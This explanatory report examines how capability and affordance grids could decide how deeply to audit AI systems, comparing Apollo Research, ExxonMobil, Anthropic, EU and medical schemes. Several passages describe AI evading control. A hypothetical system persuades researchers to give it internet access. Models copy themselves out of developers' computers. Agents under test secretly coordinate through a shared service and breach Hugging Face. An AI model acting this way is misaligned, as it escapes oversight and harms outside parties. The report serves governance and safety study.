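# Using capability and affordance grids to decide how deeply to audit AI systems

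## Why capability and affordances are used to decide audit depth

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system or the company that develops it. Auditors test what the system can do and how it tends to behave, read the developer's records, and check whether the developer follows its own rules and the law. Some audits take a few weeks and rely largely on what the company tells the auditors, while others take months or years and draw on internal documents, staff interviews and direct access to the model. Audit depth is how much auditor time, access, data and computing power an audit uses.

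Auditors can't examine every AI system deeply, so some governance schemes use two coarse ratings, capability and affordances, to decide how much scrutiny each system gets. Capability is what a system could do if it had the means. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as tools, credentials, internet access and users. A capability and affordance grid is a table with capability levels along one side, affordance levels along the other, and the required scrutiny in each cell. The grid is practical because a regulator or a company's safety team can apply it without first estimating how likely a disaster is.

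### Few auditors, many systems

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Only four came with safety evaluations specific to the agent, and the compilers found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This suggests that agents often differ more in their tools, permissions and users than in their underlying models, which is a reason to rate affordances separately from capability.

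The supply of auditing is small by comparison. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), some testers say they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a single rate-limited connection shared with other testers. One firm that wanted to build a harder hacking test found that each unpublished software flaw it needed would cost $50,000 to $100,000. People are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. A handful of organisations do much of the deepest work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them was METR, a nonprofit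 that had published an assessment of OpenAI's rival Anthropic eleven days earlier.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of the benefits of deeper audits. They describe four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for audits of companies at or near the state of the art, with cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What auditors can detect | What can escape them |
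|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that surface under standard tests; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
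| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At these prices, a $6 million budget pays for ten to twenty audits at AAL-1 or about six at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues want auditing effort to go where it is most useful. They recommend AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, but they don't otherwise say which systems should get which level. A grid is one way to assign those levels.

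Two pieces of work on Anthropic from autumn 2026 illustrate how audit depth varies in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from one internal company document for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and described the result as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR drew on that access in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them cannot show what the lighter one missed. The public also did not get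 all of the added depth, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

More audit effort also helps less where nobody has settled what to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" runs ahead of the science, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to game them. Still, Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) argues that an audit doesn't have to catch everything, since finding some flaws already lowers the risk. If partial audits are worth having, it matters a good deal how a fixed amount of effort is spread.

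### The framework behind the two axes

The idea of matching audit depth to capability and affordances comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour. They start from an AI system's effects on the world and work backwards. The effects come from the system's behaviour, meaning the outputs it actually produces. Behaviour depends on what the system can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to. These in turn depend on training, computing power, security, deployment plans and the institutions in charge. Auditors can intervene anywhere along this chain, so "auditing" in the paper includes tests of dangerous capabilities as well as checks that rules are followed.

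The ratings apply to a system, which may be more than a model. A system includes the prompts and databases that its operators attach to the model, because these change what it can do. For example, a model with no hacking skill may gain some once its prompt includes the manual for a hacking tool.

Sharkey and colleagues split the everyday notion of capability into three kinds. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do under any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat, although it can do nothing at present. Contextual capabilities are what the system could do right now with the affordances it has. A system that has the skills to browse the web but no internet connection lacks the contextual capability to browse. Reachable capabilities also include whatever the system could do with further affordances it could obtain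 from its current ones. In the paper's example, GPT-4 may fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but if it can browse the web, it can open a calculator and get the answer.

Contextual capabilities are a subset of reachable capabilities, which are a subset of absolute capabilities. New affordances enlarge the contextual and reachable sets but do not change the absolute set.

Affordances include more than tools. The paper also counts how widely a system is distributed, from a few researchers to anyone who downloads it; the interfaces and software through which it acts; whether it learns from live interaction during training; and the guardrails that restrict it, such as a rule that it must ask permission before spending money. A system that can explain how to build a bioweapon is much more dangerous once its developer has released it for anyone to copy than when it is confined to a laboratory.

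The last term is propensity, a system's tendency to do some of the things it is capable of rather than others. GPT-3.5 could produce harmful content, as users showed by tricking it into doing so, but it had a propensity to refuse and usually did. Propensities are probably harder to test than capabilities, because a single demonstration in any setting proves that a system has a dangerous capability, while establishing a propensity requires a representative sample of all the settings the system might encounter.

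### What "proportional" leaves open

Sharkey and colleagues call for auditing that is "proportional to AI systems' capabilities and available affordances", and they illustrate this with a diagram whose two axes are absolute capabilities and available affordances. In the caption, they describe the axes as orthogonal, which here means that either can change without the other. For example, connecting a system to the internet does not make it more capable, and training it further on a sealed computer gives it no new connections. They also write in the caption that the level of auditing required increases as either one increases.

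The paper's only guidance on how much to audit is that more capability or more affordances call for more auditing. It has no table of levels or formula. Read strictly, "proportional" would require numbers for both quantities, so that a system with twice the capability could get twice the auditing, but no such numbers exist. The paper notes that capability has many dimensions and that a less capable system may have learned things that a more capable one has not.

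The rule that audits should deepen as capability and affordances increase settles only some comparisons. If one system has more of both than another, it should get the deeper audit. But a very capable system on an isolated machine and a mediocre one with authority over a company's bank accounts each exceed the other on one axis, and nothing in the paper's diagram determines which should get more of an auditor's time. Whoever draws a grid has to decide this for every such pair of cells. A grid is therefore one interpretation of "proportional"; a regulator could equally well use a continuous score, or a single threshold above which every system gets the same full audit. The paper's most specific recommendation is to audit a system whenever someone proposes to change its affordances, which determines when to audit but gives little guidance on how deep the audit should be.

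Sharkey and colleagues also have a different purpose from an agency with twelve auditors. They concentrate on extreme risks, say openly that they put safety and assurance ahead of cost, and ask how much auditing a dangerous system should have. The agency would have to use a grid to decide which system goes without an audit, which is a harder question.

Capability and affordances may become correlated among highly capable systems, according to the paper. Such systems are expensive and attractive to thieves, and they are also more likely to be able to copy themselves out of the developer's computers. Theft or self-copying would give a powerful system affordances that nobody intended it to have. This is consistent with the claim that the axes are orthogonal, because two things that can vary separately may still tend to occur together. But it means that a very capable system with hardly any access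 may not stay in that cell of the grid.

The paper also describes a hypothetical dangerous system that tries to leave that cell. Its only link to the outside is a terminal through which researchers talk to it, but with enough capability it might persuade them to connect it to the internet. Its contextual capabilities would be small and its reachable capabilities dangerously large. An auditor who considered only its present access would rate it far too low.

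Axios reported that OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during safety testing in July 2026. A scale of affordances that counted only public release would put a model still in testing at the bottom.

### Expected harm and the risk matrix

Expected harm is the usual starting point for judging whether a grid allocates audit effort well. It is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome over a stated period by the size of its harm, then adding up the results.

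Expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

Suppose that over the coming year, a hotel chain's AI booking assistant has a 10% chance of issuing a batch of mistaken refunds, which would cost $200,000, and a 1% chance of leaking guest records, which would cost $5 million. The expected harm is $20,000 from the refunds and $50,000 from the leak, for a total of $70,000.

Many organisations lack such figures or do not trust them, so they use a risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority level to each combination of likelihood and severity categories. The hotel chain might call a likelihood below 5% low and one above 25% high, and a loss below $100,000 minor and one above $1 million severe.

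| | Minor | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Medium | High | High |
| Medium likelihood | Low | Medium | High |
| Low likelihood | Low | Low | Medium |

The refunds have medium likelihood and moderate severity, while the leak has low likelihood but is severe. Both are rated medium priority, although the expected harm from the leak is two and a half times as large.

Categories of this kind form an ordinal scale, which shows that "severe" is worse than "moderate" but not by how much. People often number the categories 1, 2 and 3 and multiply the numbers as if calculating expected harm. The refunds would then score 2 × 2 = 4 and the leak 1 × 3 = 3, which ranks the smaller risk higher. If the severities were numbered 1, 2 and 5 instead, their order would be the same, but the leak would score 5 and the refunds 4. Because the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of labels,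 numbers from an ordinal scale cannot properly be added or multiplied. In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the conditions under which risk matrices misrank risks.

### Components and causes

A capability and affordance grid looks like a risk matrix, usually with the same ordinal categories, and has a verdict in each cell. The axes of a risk matrix, likelihood and severity, are components of risk, and their product for a given outcome is by definition the expected harm. Capability and affordances are instead causes of risk. Sharkey and colleagues make this point in defending their focus on affordances, which they call "more direct causes of risk" than the old division between training and deployment.

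Capability and affordances can each affect both how likely a mistake is and how large it could be. If the hotel chain lets its assistant pay suppliers as well as guests, that single change in affordances makes a costly mistake more likely and the worst mistake larger. Greater capability can do the same, or the opposite, since a more competent assistant may make fewer errors. The effects of capability and affordances also depend on each other. A system in cold storage does no harm at any level of capability, so extra capability matters less there than in a system with thousands of users.

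The grid has no axis for some other causes of risk, including a system's propensities and the developer's precautions. Two systems in the same cell may differ greatly in how readily they deceive their users. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

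Better measurement therefore helps less with a capability and affordance grid than with a risk matrix. When a risk matrix gives the hotel chain a misleading result, exact figures for likelihood and severity correct the error, because multiplying them gives the expected harm. Exact figures for capability and affordances would not be enough, because somebody would still have to work out how much harm a given combination leads to, and with what probability.

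## How existing schemes turn levels into required scrutiny

Many published schemes sort AI systems into levels or tiers, but few use those levels to decide how deeply to audit. Most use them to decide which safeguards a developer must have in place, or how freely a system may act without a person's approval. Anyone borrowing a scheme has to check what its levels are for, because tighter limits on a system can reduce the need to audit it. For example, if a bank's reviewers distrust an AI agent and forbid it to move money, the agent can do less damage, so the bank has less reason to audit it deeply.

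### Capability as a ceiling on autonomy

Of the published schemes, ExxonMobil's looks most like a capability and affordance grid. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company rates AI agents on two five-point scales. The Autonomous Capability Level (C1 to C5) covers what an agent can technically do, and the Allowed Autonomy Level (A1 to A5) covers what the company permits it to do. The paper compares this with employment, where someone may be able to do a task and still need a manager's approval.

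| Capability | Comparable role | Highest autonomy allowed | What people do at that level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: recognises patterns or reasons simply when called | A tool | A1, "hands on" | Start each task and correct errors themselves |
| C2: reasons well enough to help people decide | Adviser | A2, "instructions on" | Ask for advice, then decide and act |
| C3: plans and uses tools to finish tasks that people define | Junior operator | A3, "eyes on" | Supervise; approve actions, or make sure that they are reversible or have a backstop |
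| C4: works out its own steps from a goal | Senior operator | A4, "mind on" | Set goals and limits beforehand; handle exceptions |
| C5: runs whole operations, monitors itself and adapts | Plant manager | A5, "mind off" | Set policies |

An agent's capability level limits its autonomy level. An agent at C3 may run at A1, A2 or A3 but no higher, so the scheme rules out ten of the 25 possible combinations. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they consider a lower level of autonomy, and if the risk is too high even at A1, the application needs a redesign before deployment.

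Zheng and colleagues use AAL to mean Allowed Autonomy Level, a scale from A1 to A5 for how freely an agent may act. Brundage and colleagues use the same abbreviation for AI Assurance Level, an unrelated scale from AAL-1 to AAL-4 for how thoroughly auditors examine a company.

Most of what matters depends on the risk assessment, which is separate from the two scales. ExxonMobil's reviewers use questionnaires, trained risk advisers and an approval process that the company had already used for two years on other AI projects. They consider the potential impact, whether actions are reversible, who is accountable and what mitigations exist. Zheng and colleagues advise readers who have no such process to set one up. A company that copied only the levels would know the maximum autonomy it could give an agent, but would still have to work out how much is appropriate.

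Two deployed systems illustrate the procedure. The first finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that collects live sensor readings from drilling. A supervising agent passes each request to specialised agents, which might detect a gap, read the logs to find the cause and start a job to fill in the missing data. Each specialised agent rates only C3, but the reviewers rated the whole system C4 because together the agents can take a goal such as "find and fix data gaps" and carry it through. ExxonMobil runs the system at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data that depends on the platform. A person watches the outcomes and approves the consequential actions.

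The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It searches databases, reads engineering drawings and runs calculations to size equipment. Its reviewers rated it C3, and ExxonMobil runs it at A2, so it only gives advice.

The reasons for the two decisions are more informative than the levels. ExxonMobil can check the data system's output against known facts and reverse its repairs. Nobody can check the engineering system's conclusions in the same way, and wrongly sized equipment is very hard to correct once it is down a well. Making the engineering system more capable would not solve this problem. However, Zheng and colleagues expect some of the current system's narrower tasks to move up to A3 as methods for verifying them improve, without a change in its capability rating.

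The two deployments show that a large company can operate a scheme of this kind, and that its reviewers will sometimes hold a system below its ceiling. Zheng and colleagues also conclude from them that the framework manages risk effectively, which seems too strong. They give no incident figures for either system, don't compare the two with agents the company governs in another way, and leave for future work how much level judgments vary across applications.

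In a capability and affordance grid, both ratings describe the system and the cell gives the audit depth, whereas in ExxonMobil's scheme only capability describes the system, and the level of autonomy is the decision. Allowed autonomy is also only one part of a system's affordances as Sharkey and colleagues define them, so two agents at A3 may have very different tools, data and numbers of users. ExxonMobil's reviewers would have to notice this when they answer the risk question. Zheng and colleagues write that A4 and A5 need much stronger justification than the lower levels, but they don't assign an audit depth to any level.

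*The AI Risk Matrix* (Campbell and Siegel, 2025), from Scale AI, rates systems on the user's intent, the system's responsibility and the model's agency. The three tiers of agency are tools, agents and collectives of agents. A base model counts as a tool, but becomes an agent once someone gives it a web browser and a code interpreter. The agency rating therefore reflects affordances well, but it combines what a model can do and what it has access to in a single rating. Campbell and Siegel offer the matrix as a way of thinking about threats, and a high rating doesn't oblige anyone to act.

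### Tiers that call for safeguards

In AI policy, "risk tier" usually means a category that determines safeguards. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines the term most carefully, describing risk tiers as categories based on expected harm that specify in advance which mitigations and responses apply to systems at each level. The memo reports on a meeting the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society.

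Caputo and colleagues illustrate their approach with four tiers (acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable), but they leave the number open because they think it should depend on how much risk society will tolerate. A fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable at an 85% chance and unacceptable at 95%, while a serious harm might be acceptable at 1% and unacceptable at 5%. Each cut-off combines a probability with a severity, so the tiers amount to a risk matrix with numbers on its axes.

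In the memo, Caputo and colleagues rank three ways of placing a system in a tier. They want risk managers to use numerical estimates where possible. They think cybersecurity is a good candidate because organisations already report many attacks and AI will probably cause minor harms there before major ones, which gives forecasters evidence to learn from. Where numerical estimates aren't possible, risk managers should write a set of representative harmful scenarios and judge how far a system has gone towards making each one real. Tiers based on capability alone are their last choice, for risks that suit neither method.

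One objection to capability tiers is that harm also depends on who uses a system and on the defences around it. A released model can move to a higher risk tier without changing, for example when a skilled new criminal group appears or someone discovers a new way around the model's refusals, even though a capability test would give the same result as before.

Caputo and colleagues also recommend safety buffers, so that measurement error doesn't place a borderline system in too low a tier. The buffer should be larger where measurement is poorer, and also larger in higher tiers.

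Once a system has a tier, a regulator could mandate particular mitigations regardless of cost, or the company could choose mitigations from a menu until the risk was acceptable. In the memo's invented example, a new technique for making a model refuse harmful requests might reduce misuse by 10% at a cost of $500,000. Outside auditors only verify that the company has done what it said. The memo gives no rule for how much auditing each tier should get, although a definition based on expected harm would be a natural starting point for one.

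Frontier companies have mostly gone straight to the option that Caputo and colleagues rank last. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They looked for a set of "if-then" pairs. If a measure of risk, typically a capability test result, reaches a certain threshold, then a measure of the company's safeguards must reach a matching threshold. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

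Two of the study's findings bear on audit depth. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues assessed the companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. Still, a company whose framework doesn't mention auditors is very unlikely to use its thresholds to allocate their time.

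Anthropic's policy has changed a good deal since it first appeared in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the original version paired levels of capability with "AI Safety Levels", which were packages of safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put the right package in place in time. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, has four thresholds:

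- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.
- A model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge.
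- AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself.

For each threshold, the policy gives Anthropic's plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. The recommendations mostly call for a "strong argument" that a certain kind of catastrophe won't happen. They suggest measures that companies will probably need in order to make that argument, but no longer prescribe a fixed set.

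The threshold for misaligned systems is in effect one cell of a capability and affordance grid, the one with moderate capability and high affordances. Anthropic expects it to apply first to systems used heavily inside AI companies, where they could manipulate the training of their successors. Developers must also make a stronger argument as the risk grows, though how strong depends on how hard the risk is to rule out and not on a table. At first the argument may be fairly simple and rest on the models' limitations. Once that no longer suffices, developers will probably need some combination of monitoring, access restrictions and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive.

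The threshold for automated research comes closer to requiring an outside audit. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. At that point, Anthropic plans to have at least one expert and disinterested outside party review its public risk reports. An outside review could also happen without a capability trigger. According to Anthropic's version history, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, gained the power in April 2026 to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

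A single threshold divides models into two groups, so it can trigger outside review but can't determine how to divide auditors' effort among many systems. It can also be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached an earlier version of its threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. By then it had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That commitment depends on comparing a new model with an old one, which is often easier than deciding whether the new model has reached an absolute level.

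### Audit levels without an assignment rule

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in detail but gives hardly any rule for deciding when each applies. At AAL-1, auditors query the model from outside, with its safety filters on and off, and read a limited set of internal documents. At AAL-2, they can remove every safeguard, see samples of training logs, interview staff across the company and rerun some of its tests. At AAL-3, they see the internals of every model and may examine any decision. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections and physical tests of hardware for tampering.

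Brundage and colleagues give only general advice on choosing a level, because they think the choice depends on too many factors for anyone to be more prescriptive yet. They suggest lower levels where a mistaken audit would do less damage, and higher levels for risks that worry people more or for companies with strong incentives to cut corners.

Brundage and colleagues' two recommendations, AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the most advanced companies, imply a crude scale. They count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The most advanced companies might be those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art at the time. The scale's only axis is capability relative to competitors, so it leaves out affordances. It would also exclude a specialised biology model with poor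 general scores, however dangerous the model was. They acknowledge this and suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could bring such models in.

Writing these levels into the cells of a grid creates two practical problems. First, grids are used to rate individual systems, while the higher assurance levels apply to whole companies. If one of a company's ten systems falls in a high cell, the regulator has to decide whether that justifies examining the other nine. Second, the upper levels may not be available yet, so a grid could require an audit of its most dangerous systems that nobody knows how to carry out. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They estimated that, with large investments, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

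Any threshold will also subject some harmless systems to burdensome audits and let some dangerous ones escape them. As one remedy, Brundage and colleagues mention letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions. They report that outside assessors, who can't test everything, already choose their work partly by a system's expected risk and partly by how much they would learn from it. A grid doesn't include how much assessors would learn, but that is a sensible consideration for a young profession still working out its methods.

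### Full and reduced evaluation in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, how much testing a model gets depends first on the computing power used to train it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²³ operations must meet transparency and copyright requirements. Those whose models used more than 10²⁵ must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms that stem from the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the higher threshold within a few years.

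The Code's risk tiers determine safeguards rather than the required scrutiny. For each systemic risk, a company defines measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. The tiers may also reflect the model's propensities or risk estimates. The company then describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and explains how it will judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't fix the number of tiers or where they begin.

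Separate provisions govern how deeply companies evaluate a model. Throughout the model's life, companies run light tests, which may be automated, at trigger points that they choose and must justify. The Code's examples include elapsed time, training compute, user access and affordances. Worrying results can lead companies to test more broadly or deeply. They must also carry out a full assessment, at least before putting the model on the market. This includes rigorous evaluations with serious attempts to draw out hidden capabilities, and the Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions.

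One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which has typically been through the full assessment already or was on the market before the Code came out. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. On quick tests of general and risk-specific capabilities, the new model must score no higher than the reference, apart from negligible or harmless differences. There must also be no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards, and no other reason for concern, that would materially increase the risk.

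A smaller and cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested would often qualify. The exemption applies to one risk at a time, so a model might need outside evaluation for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The exemption also spares the company from giving outside evaluators free access to the model after release, which the Code otherwise requires. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped.

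This rule does set audit depth, and it needs no absolute scale because it compares each model with a known one. But it relies much more on capability than on affordances. Suppose a company gives its smaller model access to customers' email accounts. The model's benchmark scores may not change, and the list of differences the company must check omits affordances. The company would have to recognise that the new access creates a different route to harm or another reason for concern. A careful company should notice this, because elsewhere in the chapter the European Commission lists access to tools, the number of users and the degree of human oversight as sources of systemic risk.

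The other exception applies when a company searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find qualified evaluators. It may then go ahead without them, as long as it accounts for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because qualified auditors are scarce, this exception could matter a great deal, and it makes evaluation shallower for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the model is.

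### A medical grid that sets depth of review

Medical regulators have used a two-axis grid for software since 2014, when the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published it. The grid covers software that serves a medical purpose by itself, such as a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. One axis rates how serious the patient's situation is, and the other rates how much the software's output contributes to the medical decision. Each cell places the software in one of four categories, with IV the highest.

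| Patient's situation | Informs care | Drives care | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

A regulator has to attach consequences to the categories before they determine the depth of review. EU guidance from 2019 does this by matching them to the classes in the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Software in category IV belongs in class III, category III in class IIb, and categories I and II in class IIa. For class III, an independent assessment organisation examines the technical file of every product. For class IIb, it examines at least one representative product from each group of similar devices, and for class IIa at least one from each broader category. The nine cells therefore lead to three depths of review, which differ mainly in the share of products examined. A similar rule for AI agents might have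 auditors examine every system in the top cells and a sample of those in lower cells.

The medical axes are more directly related to harm than capability and affordances are. A patient's situation indicates how bad an error could be, and the role of the output indicates how directly an error would reach the patient. The second axis resembles an affordance, since software that only informs a doctor has less influence than software that makes the diagnosis. Neither axis measures the software's competence. Medical regulators can work this way because a manufacturer has to state what its product is for. The developer of a general-purpose AI agent often can't say whether its users will ask it to plan a holiday or run a payroll, which is one reason AI schemes use capability instead.

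### The schemes compared

None of the AI schemes combines capability and affordances to set audit depth. Sharkey and colleagues' "proportional" auditing implies a grid that would do so, but its axes would have to come from one kind of scheme and its obligations from another.

| Scheme | Axes | Levels | Rule | What the level determines | Sets audit depth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil framework (Zheng and colleagues) | Autonomous capability; allowed autonomy | 5 and 5 | Capability caps autonomy; a separate risk question settles the choice | Permitted autonomy | No |
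| AI Risk Matrix (Campbell and Siegel) | User intent; system responsibility; model agency | 3 for agency | None | Nothing binding | No |
| Oxford Martin risk tiers (Caputo and colleagues) | Probability and severity of harm, where measurable | Open; 4 in the example | Expected harm places a system in a tier | Safeguards, or no deployment | No |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (Anthropic) | Mainly capability; one threshold adds access and reliance | 4 separate thresholds | Crossing a threshold calls for stronger safeguards and arguments | Safeguards and evidence | Partly: plans at one threshold include outside review |
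| AI Assurance Levels (Brundage and colleagues) | Closeness to the state of the art, for the two recommendations | 4 | AAL-1 as floor; AAL-2 as goal for the most advanced companies | Auditors' time, access and methods | Yes, but mostly without saying who gets which level |
| EU Code, risk tiers (European Commission) | Capability; optionally propensities and risk estimates | Each company decides | Reaching a tier calls for planned safeguards | Safeguards and whether to proceed | No |
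| EU Code, evaluation rules (European Commission) | Comparison with a reference model, risk by risk | Light tests; full assessment with or without outsiders | A "similarly safe or safer" model needs no outside evaluators | Depth and independence of testing | Yes |
| Medical software grid, as applied in the EU | Patient's situation; role of the software's output | 3 and 3, giving 4 categories | Category determines device class | Share of products whose files assessors examine | Yes |

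## Placing a system on the grid

Once a regulator or company has drawn up a grid, a rater assigns each system to a cell. The rater may work for the developer, a regulator or an audit firm. The rater decides what counts as the system, then chooses its capability level and its affordance level, and the matching cell gives the audit depth. Two careful raters can disagree on any of these three choices. Because the levels are broad, a modest disagreement near a boundary can move a system into another cell and multiply the cost of its audit.

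### Deciding what counts as the system

Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and databases as part of a system, and they point out that a new system prompt could change a deployed system enough to justify another audit. Linking several models so that one works on another's output also changes what they can do together. Even under Sharkey and colleagues' definition, a rater has to decide whether several cooperating agents are one system or many. A narrower boundary would have lowered the rating of ExxonMobil's data-repair system from C4 to C3.

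Agents sometimes cooperate when nobody intends them to. In the weeks before the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI was training and testing agents that it meant to keep apart. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found they could leave notes for one another in a shared service for installing software, and they used it to divide up work and pass on discoveries. OpenAI concluded that this let them do far more than any one agent might have done alone. A rater who followed the design of the tests would have rated a single agent, and the rating would have been too low.

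The rater also has to decide which settings to rate. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) graded released versions of AI agents on an eight-level scale of how well their developers had built in safeguards. Six of the seven frameworks (kits for building agents) in the sample failed the safety requirements. Three of those six failed only because a safeguard they offer, such as a limit on the number of steps an agent may take, is off by default. One rater could fairly assess such a product as shipped, and another as a careful customer would set it up.

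### Rating capability

The best-known single measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon, from the testing organisation METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent should complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. A grid could use this measure, for example by rating as highly capable any system with a horizon above eight hours.

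However, uneven abilities can't be summarized in one number. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers that a computer can check. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Results vary widely even among software tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

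METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. AI capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update also found weaknesses in models' judgement. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models had designed useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). One rater could therefore rate such a model high for coding, while another rated it medium for overall research ability. The skill that matters most for an audit is the one through which the system could do most damage. That depends on where the system will work, so the rater needs to consider deployment before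 choosing a capability level.

A test result is only a lower bound on what a system can do, since the system may have an ability that the testers didn't find the right way to draw out. METR first tries a model on a small set of tasks, chooses the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then gives the model six attempts at each task in a larger set, within limits on time and text. A team that prepared less or allowed less text could get a lower score from the same model.

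A failed test may prove little about what a system can't do, as OpenAI's experience shows. The evaluation that led to the breach used a set of 898 hacking tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI had never seen any of its models produce a correct answer to 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the breach. The agents' failures had given OpenAI no reason to think that they couldn't break into a real company.

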